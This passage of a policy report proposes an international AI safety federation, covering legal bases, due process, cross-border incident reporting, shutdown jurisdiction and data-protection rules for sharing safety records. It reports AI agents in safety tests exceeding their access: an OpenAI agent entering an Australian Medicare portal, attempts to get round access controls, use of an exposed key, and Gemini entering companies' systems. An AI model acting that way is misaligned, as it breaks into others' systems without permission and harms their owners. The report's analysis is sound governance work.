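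An AI federation could publish its first standards within a year on this basis, and the existing network of institutes has already issued guidance on evaluation that is a form of soft law. A list would take longer because people would have to trust the assessments behind it. It would also need private companies to fill the role of the banks. Every developer would have to depend on these companies, and the companies would need their own reasons to avoid a listed country. Cloud providers, chip makers and insurers are the obvious candidates, but no law yet requires them to take extra care with a country that supervises AI badly. Several cloud and chip companies also develop AI or invest in developers, which gives them a reason to overlook poor supervision.

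### Which basis suits which task

These designs can work together, as they already do in finance and aviation. Different functions of a federation need different amounts of law. Sharing methods requires none. Warnings and joint tests can run on pooled national powers, but members need to have such powers, so domestic legislation comes first. Audits of the member bodies could follow once there are enough powers to audit, and those that pass could then be rewarded with access to markets or chips. Only inspection on foreign soil strictly requires a treaty. Starting with a treaty would make the useful and achievable functions depend on the one that the United States is least likely to accept. The drawback of starting small is that the states with the most dangerous models can stay outside for years, and nothing in the IOSCO method would bring them in.

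### Due process and the Kadi judgment

Once a federation's findings can shut a company out of its market, the company will want to contest them. A counter-terrorism case settled what happens when there is no procedure for doing so. In October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the EU did so by regulation. Nobody told Kadi the evidence against him, and the UN had no independent body he could appeal to.

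Kadi sued in the EU courts. He lost in 2005, when the lower court held that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. The European Court of Justice reversed this on 3 September 2008. It accepted that it had no authority over the Security Council, but held that it must review every EU measure, including one that implements a UN obligation, against fundamental rights. The regulation violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property, so the court annulled it as it applied to him. It left the freeze in place for three months so the EU could fix the procedure.

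The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons and listed him again. The EU courts struck down that listing too. In July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that an authority listing someone must disclose enough for that person to respond, and must have adequate evidence for at least one of its reasons. The authority may keep evidence secret from the person, but it must let the judges see it, or they will decide without it.

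The litigation led the Security Council to create an independent ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests for removal from the Al-Qaeda list. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides otherwise or a member refers the case to the full Council. The UN took Kadi off its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

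The main lesson for a federation is that a member body remains answerable for its decisions even when it follows the secretariat. If the EU AI Office restricted a model because the federation had classed it as dangerous, the developer would sue in Luxembourg, and the judges would ask for the reasons and the evidence. The Office could not rely on a test report supplied in confidence by another member unless that member had agreed in advance to let the court see it. Courts elsewhere may be more deferential, particularly on national security, so a restriction based on the same warning could be upheld in one country and struck down in another.

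Pooled national powers have an advantage here, because a national authority issues each order and the ordinary courts can review it. A treaty body usually has immunity from lawsuits, so it would need its own review system. The European Court of Human Rights accepted such immunity in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), partly because the employees had another reasonable way to pursue their claims. A blacklist is the weakest of the four in this respect, because it takes effect through the choices of private firms and leaves a developer with no official order to challenge.

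Secret orders are a problem with national governments too. When Commerce cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. By contrast, according to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, the British committee concluded from its own inquiry that the public, Parliament and companies are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right they have to challenge them.

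A federation with any power to restrict a model would need a review procedure with at least these parts:

- written reasons, specific enough for the developer to answer them
- a hearing before the decision, or within days afterwards if the danger is too urgent to wait
- an independent reviewer with technical help and clearance to see confidential test results
- authority for that reviewer to lift or narrow the measure, instead of merely advising
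- automatic expiry unless the federation renews the measure on fresh evidence

Affected users also deserve a hearing, since a hospital that depends on a suspended model may suffer more than the model's developer. Members could ask the reviewer to consider the opposite complaint too, that the federation had evidence of danger and did nothing. Neither Kadi's case nor the UN's ombudsperson covers this. Speed would matter more than it did for Kadi's bank accounts, because his money was still there after eleven years. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year, so even a six-month wait for a ruling would usually be too long to help a developer who was in the right.

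## Reporting and responding when an AI incident crosses a border

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got into a non-public part of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's national health insurance. OpenAI told the government in September. The damage was small. The agent read internal files, but neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. The warning took twelve weeks to arrive and another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, even though this should have been an easy case for cross-border warning. The United States and Australia are close allies, and OpenAI wanted Australia's goodwill.

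### Who knew what, and when

On 23 November the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them in order and is the source for most of the entries below. The entry on the 1 September meeting comes from Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). The entry on the report to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

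| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal | Nobody |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and does not report the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address that takes security tips from the public | OpenAI, since nobody has read the email |
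| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, find the email in a daily sweep | The agency's security team |
| 14 September | The team starts checking the flaw and alerts the agency's technology executives | The agency's executives |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency reports to the Signals Directorate | The national cyber agency |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute | The centre of government |
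| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York | The public |

By this count, the breach went unnoticed for 54 days, OpenAI took another 29 to report it, and the report then spent nine days inside the Australian government. A reporting deadline for developers would have shortened only the 29-day delay. Services Australia had not noticed the intruder, and OpenAI discovered the breach only because its agents' break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face, prompted a review of billions of earlier runs. A duty to report therefore has to come with a duty for developers to keep records of what their agents do in tests and review them promptly. Google was also slow. It acknowledged on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May, Mynavi News reports.

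OpenAI attributed its month of silence to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. But the facts were still not settled when the month ended. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. The company's later public statement, reproduced at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Australia would have been better off with an early report and a correction. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

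The choice of channel also caused delay. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", so the staff who opened it began testing whether the flaw was real. That process suits a stranger's tip about a bug, but not a report that a foreign company's agent has been inside a government system. The Australian AI Safety Institute, the obvious body to represent the country in a federation, was among the last to hear.

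### What the law required

No law in either country clearly obliged OpenAI to tell Australia. Australian law requires operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, as an Australian minister noted in CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. An organisation that loses personal data must also notify the privacy regulator if serious harm is likely. Both duties fall on the victim, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and the privacy rule doesn't cover aggregate statistics. Services Australia has also been slow to report under that rule. An audit found that 117 of the 165 breaches it reported over seven years took 50 days or more to reach the regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

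In the United States, the closest thing to a duty to report was a California law. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach that exposed health statistics would probably fall outside it. Even a qualifying report would have gone to the state office, and the law does not require California to pass it to the Australian government. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws did not cover another episode, in which OpenAI's agents misused a German wiki.

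Criminal law didn't help either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told Parliament they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked him about that.

### What Australia changed

The Australian government ordered a rapid review within a day of the announcement. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) asked for advice on reporting duties, thresholds and channels, and on what AI companies should have to tell the government. It also tied the review to Australia's work on common global standards for reporting safety incidents.

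On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the report. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Recommendation 4 concerns legal protection for developers and others who report incidents and near misses, modelled on an existing Australian rule that limits how agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. Recommendation 8 raises the possibility of a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm.

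Albanese also promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027. Until then Australia has only a commitment, because the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). HeadTopics expects national standards by the end of 2026 to prescribe how companies must notify, but it is still unclear how long they will have to do so.

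OpenAI changed its reporting practice faster than the law changed. Kwon promised immediate notice to anyone its agents affect, and the company alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*. He also supported mandatory reporting. His promise is voluntary, so it covers only OpenAI and lasts only as long as the company chooses to keep it. An Australian statute would last longer, but like a British one, it would have little power over a developer that stays out of the country's market.

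### Lessons from epidemics and reactors

Two older sets of binding rules deal with the same problem. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted it only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months. The International Health Regulations predate that convention, but the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote them in 2005, after China concealed the early spread of SARS.

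| Decision | International Health Regulations | Nuclear convention | A rule that would have suited the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The state where the event happens | The state responsible for the reactor or other source | The developer, or the victim if it notices first |
| Threshold | Two of four warning signs | A release that could affect safety in another state | Unauthorised access to someone else's system, whatever the damage |
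| Deadline | 24 hours after the state assesses the event | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | 24 hours after the developer has good reason to suspect it |
| Recipient | WHO, through a national contact point that answers day and night | The states at risk, directly or through the IAEA | The victim and a national contact point, with a copy to the secretariat |
| Unsure facts | States can consult WHO in confidence and must send updates | States send what they have and add to it | A short first notice, then corrections |

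The health rules have the most carefully designed threshold. Officials ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the country must report the event, so it doesn't have to identify the disease first. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead sets deadlines by the type and severity of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for several other serious harms. That puts the worst emergencies first, but developers have to judge the damage before they know which deadline applies, and OpenAI spent a month on that kind of judgement.

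Which incidents must be reported depends on how the threshold is worded, as the activity of OpenAI's agents at four Australian bodies shows. At Services Australia, the agent clearly gained unauthorised access. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get round the access controls failed. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed key, and OpenAI could not tell whether the information was meant to be open. In New South Wales, a public crime-mapping tool returned internal logs. A threshold of serious harm would have covered none of the four. A threshold of unauthorised access would cover Services Australia and perhaps Victoria, and including failed attempts would add the health institute.

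A federation could ask for reports of actual or suspected access within 24 hours and of near misses once a month, which would still let members see patterns. The urgent category has to stay narrow because a lower threshold brings more false alarms and more work for whoever reads the reports.

COVID-19 tested the deadlines. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and a post on ProMED, a mailing list for disease reports, rather than from a notification by China. The regulations let WHO act on unofficial sources like these, but it must ask the government to verify the reports, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. WHO asked on 1 January and got its answer on 3 January. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of the month, but the genome did not become public until 11 January. On 20 January,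 China confirmed that people were infecting one another, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

In 2021, an independent panel requested by WHO's members concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020. It recommended that WHO be free to publish news of an outbreak immediately, without a government's approval. Unofficial reports had prompted WHO to ask questions within a day, but WHO could not make China answer fully and had no right to enter the country to investigate. The 24-hour deadline was also weak, because it starts only after the state has made its own assessment, for which the regulations allow up to 48 hours. An AI rule should start the clock when the developer first has reason to suspect an incident, and should require the developer to record that time.

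The nuclear convention has a different weakness, which is that it lets the state where the accident happened decide whether the release matters to anyone else. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility and no state issued a notification. Unlike that cloud, an AI agent's visit may leave nothing that the victim notices, so a federation would rely on security researchers, journalists and the developer's own employees much more than the IAEA does. OpenAI discussed the wiki episode publicly only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The secretariat should be able to take a report from any of these people, put it to the developer and warn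 members if the developer doesn't answer within a day.

Fear of punishment discourages reporting. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. Aviation handles this better, because American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA system within ten days normally escape a penalty. Australia's fourth recommendation supports a similar approach. Protection for AI companies should cover what they disclose in a report but leave them liable for the harm itself, or they could escape liability simply by reporting.

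All this assumes that each country has someone ready to receive a report. Even Australia, which has both a national cyber agency and an AI safety institute, took nine days to get OpenAI's notice to the centre of government. The problem was simply that OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. A federation should therefore first fund a staffed contact point in every member country, give developers the numbers, and run drills to check that someone answers. The nuclear and health rules both require such a contact. Rivals such as the United States and China may also want a direct line to each other.

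### Why one state may not switch off a system in another

A warning lets a country protect its own computers, but it does not give that country the right to stop a machine somewhere else. In the 1927 *Lotus* case between France and Turkey, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory without specific permission. A country can pass laws that cover what foreigners do abroad. Australia, for example, could make it a crime for an American company's agent to enter an Australian system, but it could not send police to California to enforce that law. Many governments and lawyers apply the same rule to officials who break into a foreign server from their own desks.

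A separate rule forbids intervention, which the International Court of Justice defined in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) as the use of coercion over matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political or economic system. Shutting down a rogue agent might not meet that test, since the aim is to stop a program, not to coerce a government. Governments disagree about whether international law prohibits remote cyber operations that fall short of intervention. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that it contains no further ban on them, while France treats a state's unauthorised entry into French systems as a possible breach of sovereignty. Britain could therefore carry out an operation in French systems that it considers lawful and France considers unlawful.

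Two exceptions might excuse a shutdown abroad. One is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state puts pressure on another state to stop breaking international law. It has to be proportionate and must not involve force, and the injured state must normally ask the other to stop first. Australia would have difficulty using this exception against the United States over a mistake by OpenAI, because a private company's mistake counts as a state's breach only in special circumstances, for example if the company was acting on the government's instructions. Australia could argue instead that the American government knew of the danger and failed in its duty to take reasonable steps, but states dispute how far that duty applies to computer networks.

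A state can invoke necessity even if nobody has done anything wrong. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage another state's essential interests. A state can't invoke necessity if it helped cause the danger. The usual example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and nobody protested. Acting against a server is harder to justify, because the same machine may also be running systems for a hospital or a bank.

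A federation would have no more legal authority to act abroad than its members have. If Australia could not lawfully disable a server in Singapore, Australia and nine partners could not do so just by voting for it. Estonia has argued that a state may take countermeasures on behalf of another state that has been injured, but France has rejected the idea and the law is unsettled.

### Built in one country, hosted in another, harmful in a third

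Suppose a Californian company trains a model, a customer uses it to run an agent on rented servers in Singapore, and the agent starts disabling hospital computers in Australia.

| Country | What it can do alone | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, where the harm occurs | Disconnect the hospitals, block the traffic and save evidence | Someone to find the agent and stop it |
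| Singapore, where the servers are | Use its own law to have the hosting company cut the agent off | Evidence strong enough to justify the order |
| United States, where the developer is | Ask the developer to withdraw the customer's access, or order it to if the law allows | Details that identify the customer's account |

If the agent uses a model running on the developer's own computers, the developer can stop it fastest. The developer can cancel the account without a government order, which cuts the agent off from the model wherever the agent is running. If the customer has downloaded the model, the developer can't stop the agent. Only the host country can, and even that won't be enough if the agent or its owner has copied it to another country. A secretariat should therefore alert the developer and the host government at the same time, without waiting to find out where the model is running.

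The United States can act quickly against a domestic developer, as the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic showed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed letting state officials intervene when a model risks going rogue, with "emergency brakes" to shut it down, according to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). Such a law could apply to the developer in this example, but it would give California no power over the servers in Singapore.

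Australia might still plead necessity if it broke into the Singaporean server itself. Keeping hospitals running is an essential interest, and the danger is immediate. The plea would depend on whether Australia had another way to stop the agent. It would fail if Singapore had someone on duty who was willing to act, but it would be much stronger if nobody in Singapore answered calls while patients were at risk. A working contact point therefore protects the host country as well as its neighbours, because it removes the neighbours' excuse for acting alone.

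Consent avoids most of these disputes. In January 2021 police in eight countries took down Emotet, a criminal network of hijacked computers, in an operation coordinated by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust. National authorities acted against the servers on their own territory, so no country had to act on another's territory without permission. Members of a federation could commit in advance to do the same, and to respond to a verified request within a few hours, either by acting on it or by refusing with reasons.

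A 2004 agreement between the United States and Liberia goes further. It lets the United States ask Liberia for permission to board a Liberian ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction, and treat silence as consent if Liberia does not respond within two hours. Few governments would accept such a rule for their data centres, but they might accept it for one narrow step, such as letting a foreign authority tell a hosting company to cut an agent's network connection while leaving the machine and its data alone.

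## Exchanging personal data lawfully

To stop the agent in the hospital example, American officials would need details that identify a customer's account. A European body that sends such details abroad is exporting personal data, which EU law restricts even when a friendly government has an urgent reason to ask for it. Security experts want more exchanges of this kind. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*, which ranks the sharing of incidents and threat intelligence second in importance among AI security priorities but sixth in cost-effectiveness.

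### Which safety records are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Even without a name, an account number, a location or an IP address is personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify the person.

| Material | Is it personal data? | What a member could send instead |
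|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Yes if it shows the account, and often from the text alone | An analyst's description of what the user tried |
| Account, payment and network identifiers | Yes | A private match against the partner's list |
| Log of an agent's actions | Often, since it can show who started the agent and whose files it opened | The sequence of attack steps, without names |
| Whistleblower report | Yes, for the whistleblower and for anyone the report accuses | The safety concern in different words |
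| Test scores, or a description of a software flaw | Normally no | The original, unless it is a commercial or security secret |

Whistleblower reports need the most care. With narrow exceptions, EU rules forbid authorities from revealing a whistleblower's identity without their consent. Even a reworded report can reveal who wrote it if only four engineers knew the facts in it.

Replacing names with codes helps only partly. In September 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that coded data is not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to find out whom the codes stand for. But the sender keeps the key, so it should assume that the export rules still apply to it. Codes also do little to protect people in free text, because a user who mentions a university, a supervisor and the date of a laboratory accident is easy to identify without a name.

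### One file, three destinations

Suppose a chatbot user in Europe has spent three weeks asking how to grow and spread a pathogen. The developer gives the log to an AI institute in an EU country. It contains the user's name, email address, IP addresses and card details, along with 200 pages of conversation. The user mentions contacts in the United States, Kenya and China, so the institute wants to warn its partners there.

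The institute first has to settle which law applies. A civilian safety body follows the GDPR. The EU AI Office follows a nearly identical regulation for EU institutions, police forces follow a separate directive, and intelligence services mostly follow national law. If the aim is a criminal investigation rather than a safety warning, the institute should bring in the police at once.

For a warning under the GDPR, the institute then works through these steps:

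1. It finds a basis in its own law for holding and using the log, and removes everything the recipient doesn't need. The card details and most of the conversation would probably go.
2. It checks for an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. If the decision covers the recipient, the file can go without further safeguards.
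3. If there is no such decision, it looks for an agreement with the recipient that contains suitable safeguards. This can be a binding treaty or a non-binding arrangement that a privacy regulator has authorised.
4. If there is no agreement either, it considers a short list of exceptions.

The AI Act's confidentiality arrangements with foreign regulators don't replace these steps, because the Act leaves data-protection law in force.

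Adequacy decisions often leave out public bodies, which is a problem for a federation made up of them. Among NAAIMES members outside the EU, Britain and South Korea have decisions that include public bodies. Canada's covers only commercial organisations, Japan's 2019 decision covers only the private sector, and Australia and Singapore have none. The European Commission's *Joint press statement by Commissioner Michael McGrath and TEZUKA Satoru* (2025) followed talks that included extending Japan's decision to the public sector. The Commission can also include public bodies from the start, as it did for Brazil in January 2026, when it allowed transfers for administrative purposes (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). Only the British decisions cover police exchanges, according to the legal publisher Chambers.

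The European Data Protection Board, a joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, sets out the requirements for data-sharing agreements between public bodies in its *Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46 (2) (a) and 46 (3) (b)* (2020). An agreement must state why the data is being shared, limit how long the recipient keeps it, and normally require the sender's permission before the recipient passes it on. It must also let people see and correct their data, complain to an independent overseer and obtain a remedy. The same conditions apply to transfers to international organisations, so a federation's secretariat would have to meet them if it held files that identify people. It could avoid most of that work by letting members send those files directly to one another.

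The exceptions are narrow. A public authority using its official powers can't rely on consent. The exception for saving lives applies only when the person the data describes is physically or legally unable to consent, so it is more likely to cover an unconscious patient than a suspect. The remaining exception, for "important reasons of public interest", applies only if EU or national law recognises the interest. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2018 on derogations of Article 49 under Regulation 2016/679* (2018), it isn't enough that a foreign authority is investigating terrorism and Europe also has laws against terrorism. A treaty in which European states promise to cooperate towards the same goal is better evidence that the law recognises the interest.

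The Biological Weapons Convention is such a treaty for this file. Every EU country, the United States, Kenya and China belong to it, and its parties undertake to cooperate in solving problems related to its aims. The institute would therefore have a good argument for using the exception to send one urgent warning, though no court has tested that argument. It could not rely on the exception routinely, because the EDPB treats regular transfers within a stable relationship as systematic, and a federation is a stable relationship. A founding treaty for the federation would strengthen the public-interest argument and could also contain the safeguards.

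### The American partner

The EU–US Data Privacy Framework is an adequacy decision that covers only companies that sign up to it. More than 3,700 organisations had done so by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). CAISI, the American testing institute, can't join because it is a government body. To send CAISI personal data, the European institute would need either an arrangement with it or the public-interest exception.

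An arrangement would also depend on American surveillance law. In two cases brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice struck down the first transatlantic framework in 2015 and the second in July 2020. In the second ruling, known as *Schrems II*, it found that American intelligence programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no independent tribunal to complain to. The court left other transfer tools in place, but because protection "must travel with the data" (EDPB, 2021), anyone who uses them must check the law and practice of the destination and stop sending data if the protection falls short.

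The present framework dates from July 2023 and relies on an executive order by President Biden that limits surveillance and creates a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the framework, arguing that this court was not independent and that bulk collection remained unlawful. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) reports that the EU's General Court rejected his challenge in September 2025. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled by 19 November 2026, so the framework is still valid.

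Some of the US institutions that the framework relies on have weakened. *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026) notes that the American board that reviews surveillance safeguards lost its quorum in January 2025, when three of its five members left. The US Supreme Court has since upheld President Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the companies' promises. Schrems's organisation, noyb, responded with the headline *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, and the EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the framework. According to Duball, a Commission official replied that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the deal rather than government access to data.

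The FTC doesn't supervise CAISI, so its independence matters little to a federation. Surveillance matters more, because an arrangement with CAISI would rely on the same executive order. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) lists the lack of legislation behind that order among critics' main complaints, and a president could revoke the order in a day. If the Court of Justice found the order inadequate, the ruling would cast doubt on the arrangement too. The court allowed no transition period in 2020, so European members need a plan for stopping transfers overnight.

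The institute would also have to arrange a remedy for the user. The US Privacy Act mostly protects citizens and permanent residents, and a 2016 law extends parts of it to Europeans only for certain records that governments share in criminal matters. Where foreign law provides no adequate remedy, the EDPB's guidelines call for a binding substitute such as arbitration. Mistakes can be expensive for the EU AI Office as well, because it is part of the Commission. In January 2025 the General Court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose IP address it had unlawfully sent to the United States. Satish thinks the case could lead to large group claims, and a misuse database could hold data on thousands of people.

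### The Kenyan partner

Exchanging personal data with Kenya may soon be easier than with the United States. On 16 November 2026 the EU and Kenya announced that they had finished two years of technical talks on mutual adequacy, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal*. But both sides must still formally adopt the decisions, as iAfrica's *EU and Kenya Agree AI Cooperation and Close Data Adequacy Talks* explains. Until they do, the institute needs an arrangement or an exception for Kenya too. Afterwards it will have to check whether the decision covers Kenyan public bodies.

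Kenyan law also governs where the file is sent after it arrives. Legal 500's *Data Without Borders?* (2026) summarises guidance that Kenya's data commissioner published in September 2026. An organisation that sends personal data out of Kenya must identify a legal basis and record the time, the recipient and the reason. The commissioner can stop a transfer even if the sender believes it has complied. Storing data on a foreign cloud server counts as a transfer, so a Kenyan institute that saved the file to its usual American cloud account could break the European sender's conditions without meaning to share it.

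### The Chinese partner

The EU has not issued an adequacy decision for China. An approved arrangement is hard to imagine while Chinese authorities have wide powers to obtain data and no independent privacy regulator can overrule them. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that Europeans' data had equivalent protection when staff in China accessed it remotely. TikTok appealed.

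The institute could still use the public-interest exception for an urgent warning, but it would have to justify each item it sent. It might need to include the name of the suspect's contact in China, but almost certainly not the 200 pages of conversation. The institute could do little if Chinese officials then used the name for another purpose.

Chinese law could also make it difficult for a partner in China to reply. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval, and Article 41 of its Personal Information Protection Law repeats the rule for personal information. Fines under the first law reach 5 million yuan, about $700,000. The EU AI Office can punish companies, so it may well count as a law-enforcement body, while a purely scientific institute may not. The rule covers data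 stored in China wherever it came from, so a Chinese partner might need permission to send back its own notes on the European file.

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has prohibited or limited commercial deals that would give China, Russia and a few other countries access to bulk sensitive data about people in the United States. The threshold for bulk data depends on its type: more than 100 people for human genomes, 10,000 for health or financial records, and 100,000 for linked identifiers such as account names and device numbers. The rule applies even if the data is coded or encrypted. One suspect's log falls far below these thresholds, and the rule exempts official US government business. But the rule would matter if American developers supplied a large database of suspicious accounts to the federation under a commercial contract and the Chinese member could search it.

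### How regulators, police and financial intelligence units share files

European financial regulators had this problem when the GDPR took effect in 2018, because they were already exchanging traders' names and bank records with foreign counterparts through IOSCO, the securities regulators' organisation. Their solution was a single arrangement that any IOSCO regulator could sign. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Notice of Administrative Arrangement for the Transfer of Personal Data* (2019) reproduces it. A recipient may use the data only for regulatory work and must tell the sender about any leak. If the recipient mishandles someone's data and the dispute can't be resolved, the sender stops transferring data to it. A group drawn from the regulators reviews how each of them applies the rules.

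Although the arrangement isn't legally binding, the EDPB's *Opinion 4/2019 on the draft Administrative Arrangement* (2019) accepted it on condition that national privacy regulators monitor it and suspend transfers if the safeguards stop working. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, authorised the EU's own markets authority to use it on terms set out in EDPS (2019). New members could join later, as Mauritius did in September 2021, according to AXIS Fiduciary. The arrangement is the best available model for a federation because one text replaces dozens of bilateral deals.

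The 2019 arrangement can't prevent a foreign court from obtaining the data. A recipient under a legal order has to notify the sender and try to limit what it hands over, but it may then comply. The arrangement also doesn't cover companies that send records directly to a foreign regulator. For a time the US Securities and Exchange Commission held up applications from European investment advisers over doubts that they could lawfully open their files to its inspectors. AI developers would have the same difficulty if a foreign institute asked them for logs. An AI version would also need stronger remedies. The 2019 text offers non-binding mediation when a complaint can't be settled, but the EDPB's later guidelines require a binding procedure if the recipient's domestic law doesn't provide adequate redress.

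Interpol handles more dangerous material, including red notices, through which it asks police around the world to find someone and hold them for extradition. Its rules forbid political, military, religious and racial cases, and its staff review notices before publishing them. Individuals can ask an independent commission to show them their file or delete it, and the commission's decisions bind Interpol. In November 2018, however, Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and had refugee status in Australia, on a red notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol's policy ruled out notices against refugees when the request came from the country they had fled. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held al-Araibi until February 2019.

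Interpol's complaints system couldn't prevent that, because most people discover a notice only when someone acts on it. National police may also keep copies after Interpol deletes the original. A federation that circulated the names of suspected AI misusers could do similar damage. A government could label a dissident a weapons risk, and developers in other countries might then close the dissident's accounts. The federation should require evidence before it circulates a name, and send every correction to everyone who received the original message.

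The Egmont Group connects more than 170 financial intelligence units, the national offices that collect banks' reports of suspicious payments, so that they can exchange information over a secure network. A unit can use the information it receives only for the agreed purpose and needs the sender's consent to pass it on. Egmont suspended Nigeria's unit in July 2017 for failing to protect confidential information and for lacking independence from the anti-corruption agency that housed it. Nigeria made the unit independent by law in 2018, and Egmont readmitted it that September.

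Suspension worked as pressure, but it couldn't recover information that had already leaked. Independence is also a question for AI institutes, since CAISI reports informally to the White House. A federation should find out who else can read a member's files before sending that member any.

### Matching lists without showing them

Two members can sometimes compare their records without sharing them in full. Suppose the European institute has a list of 300 accounts that it suspects of weapons-related misuse, and its American partner has a list of 500. Private set intersection lets them learn which accounts appear on both lists without revealing the others.

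It would be too weak to scramble each email address with a standard formula and compare the results. Anyone with a list of likely addresses could scramble those as well and look for matches. A common method adds a secret number on each side:

1. Both members turn each address into a number, using the same public formula.
2. The institute raises its numbers to a secret power. The partner raises its own to a different secret power, and they swap the results.
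3. Each member raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power and returns them.
4. An address on both lists now produces the same final number, because the order of the two powers doesn't matter. The other numbers look random.

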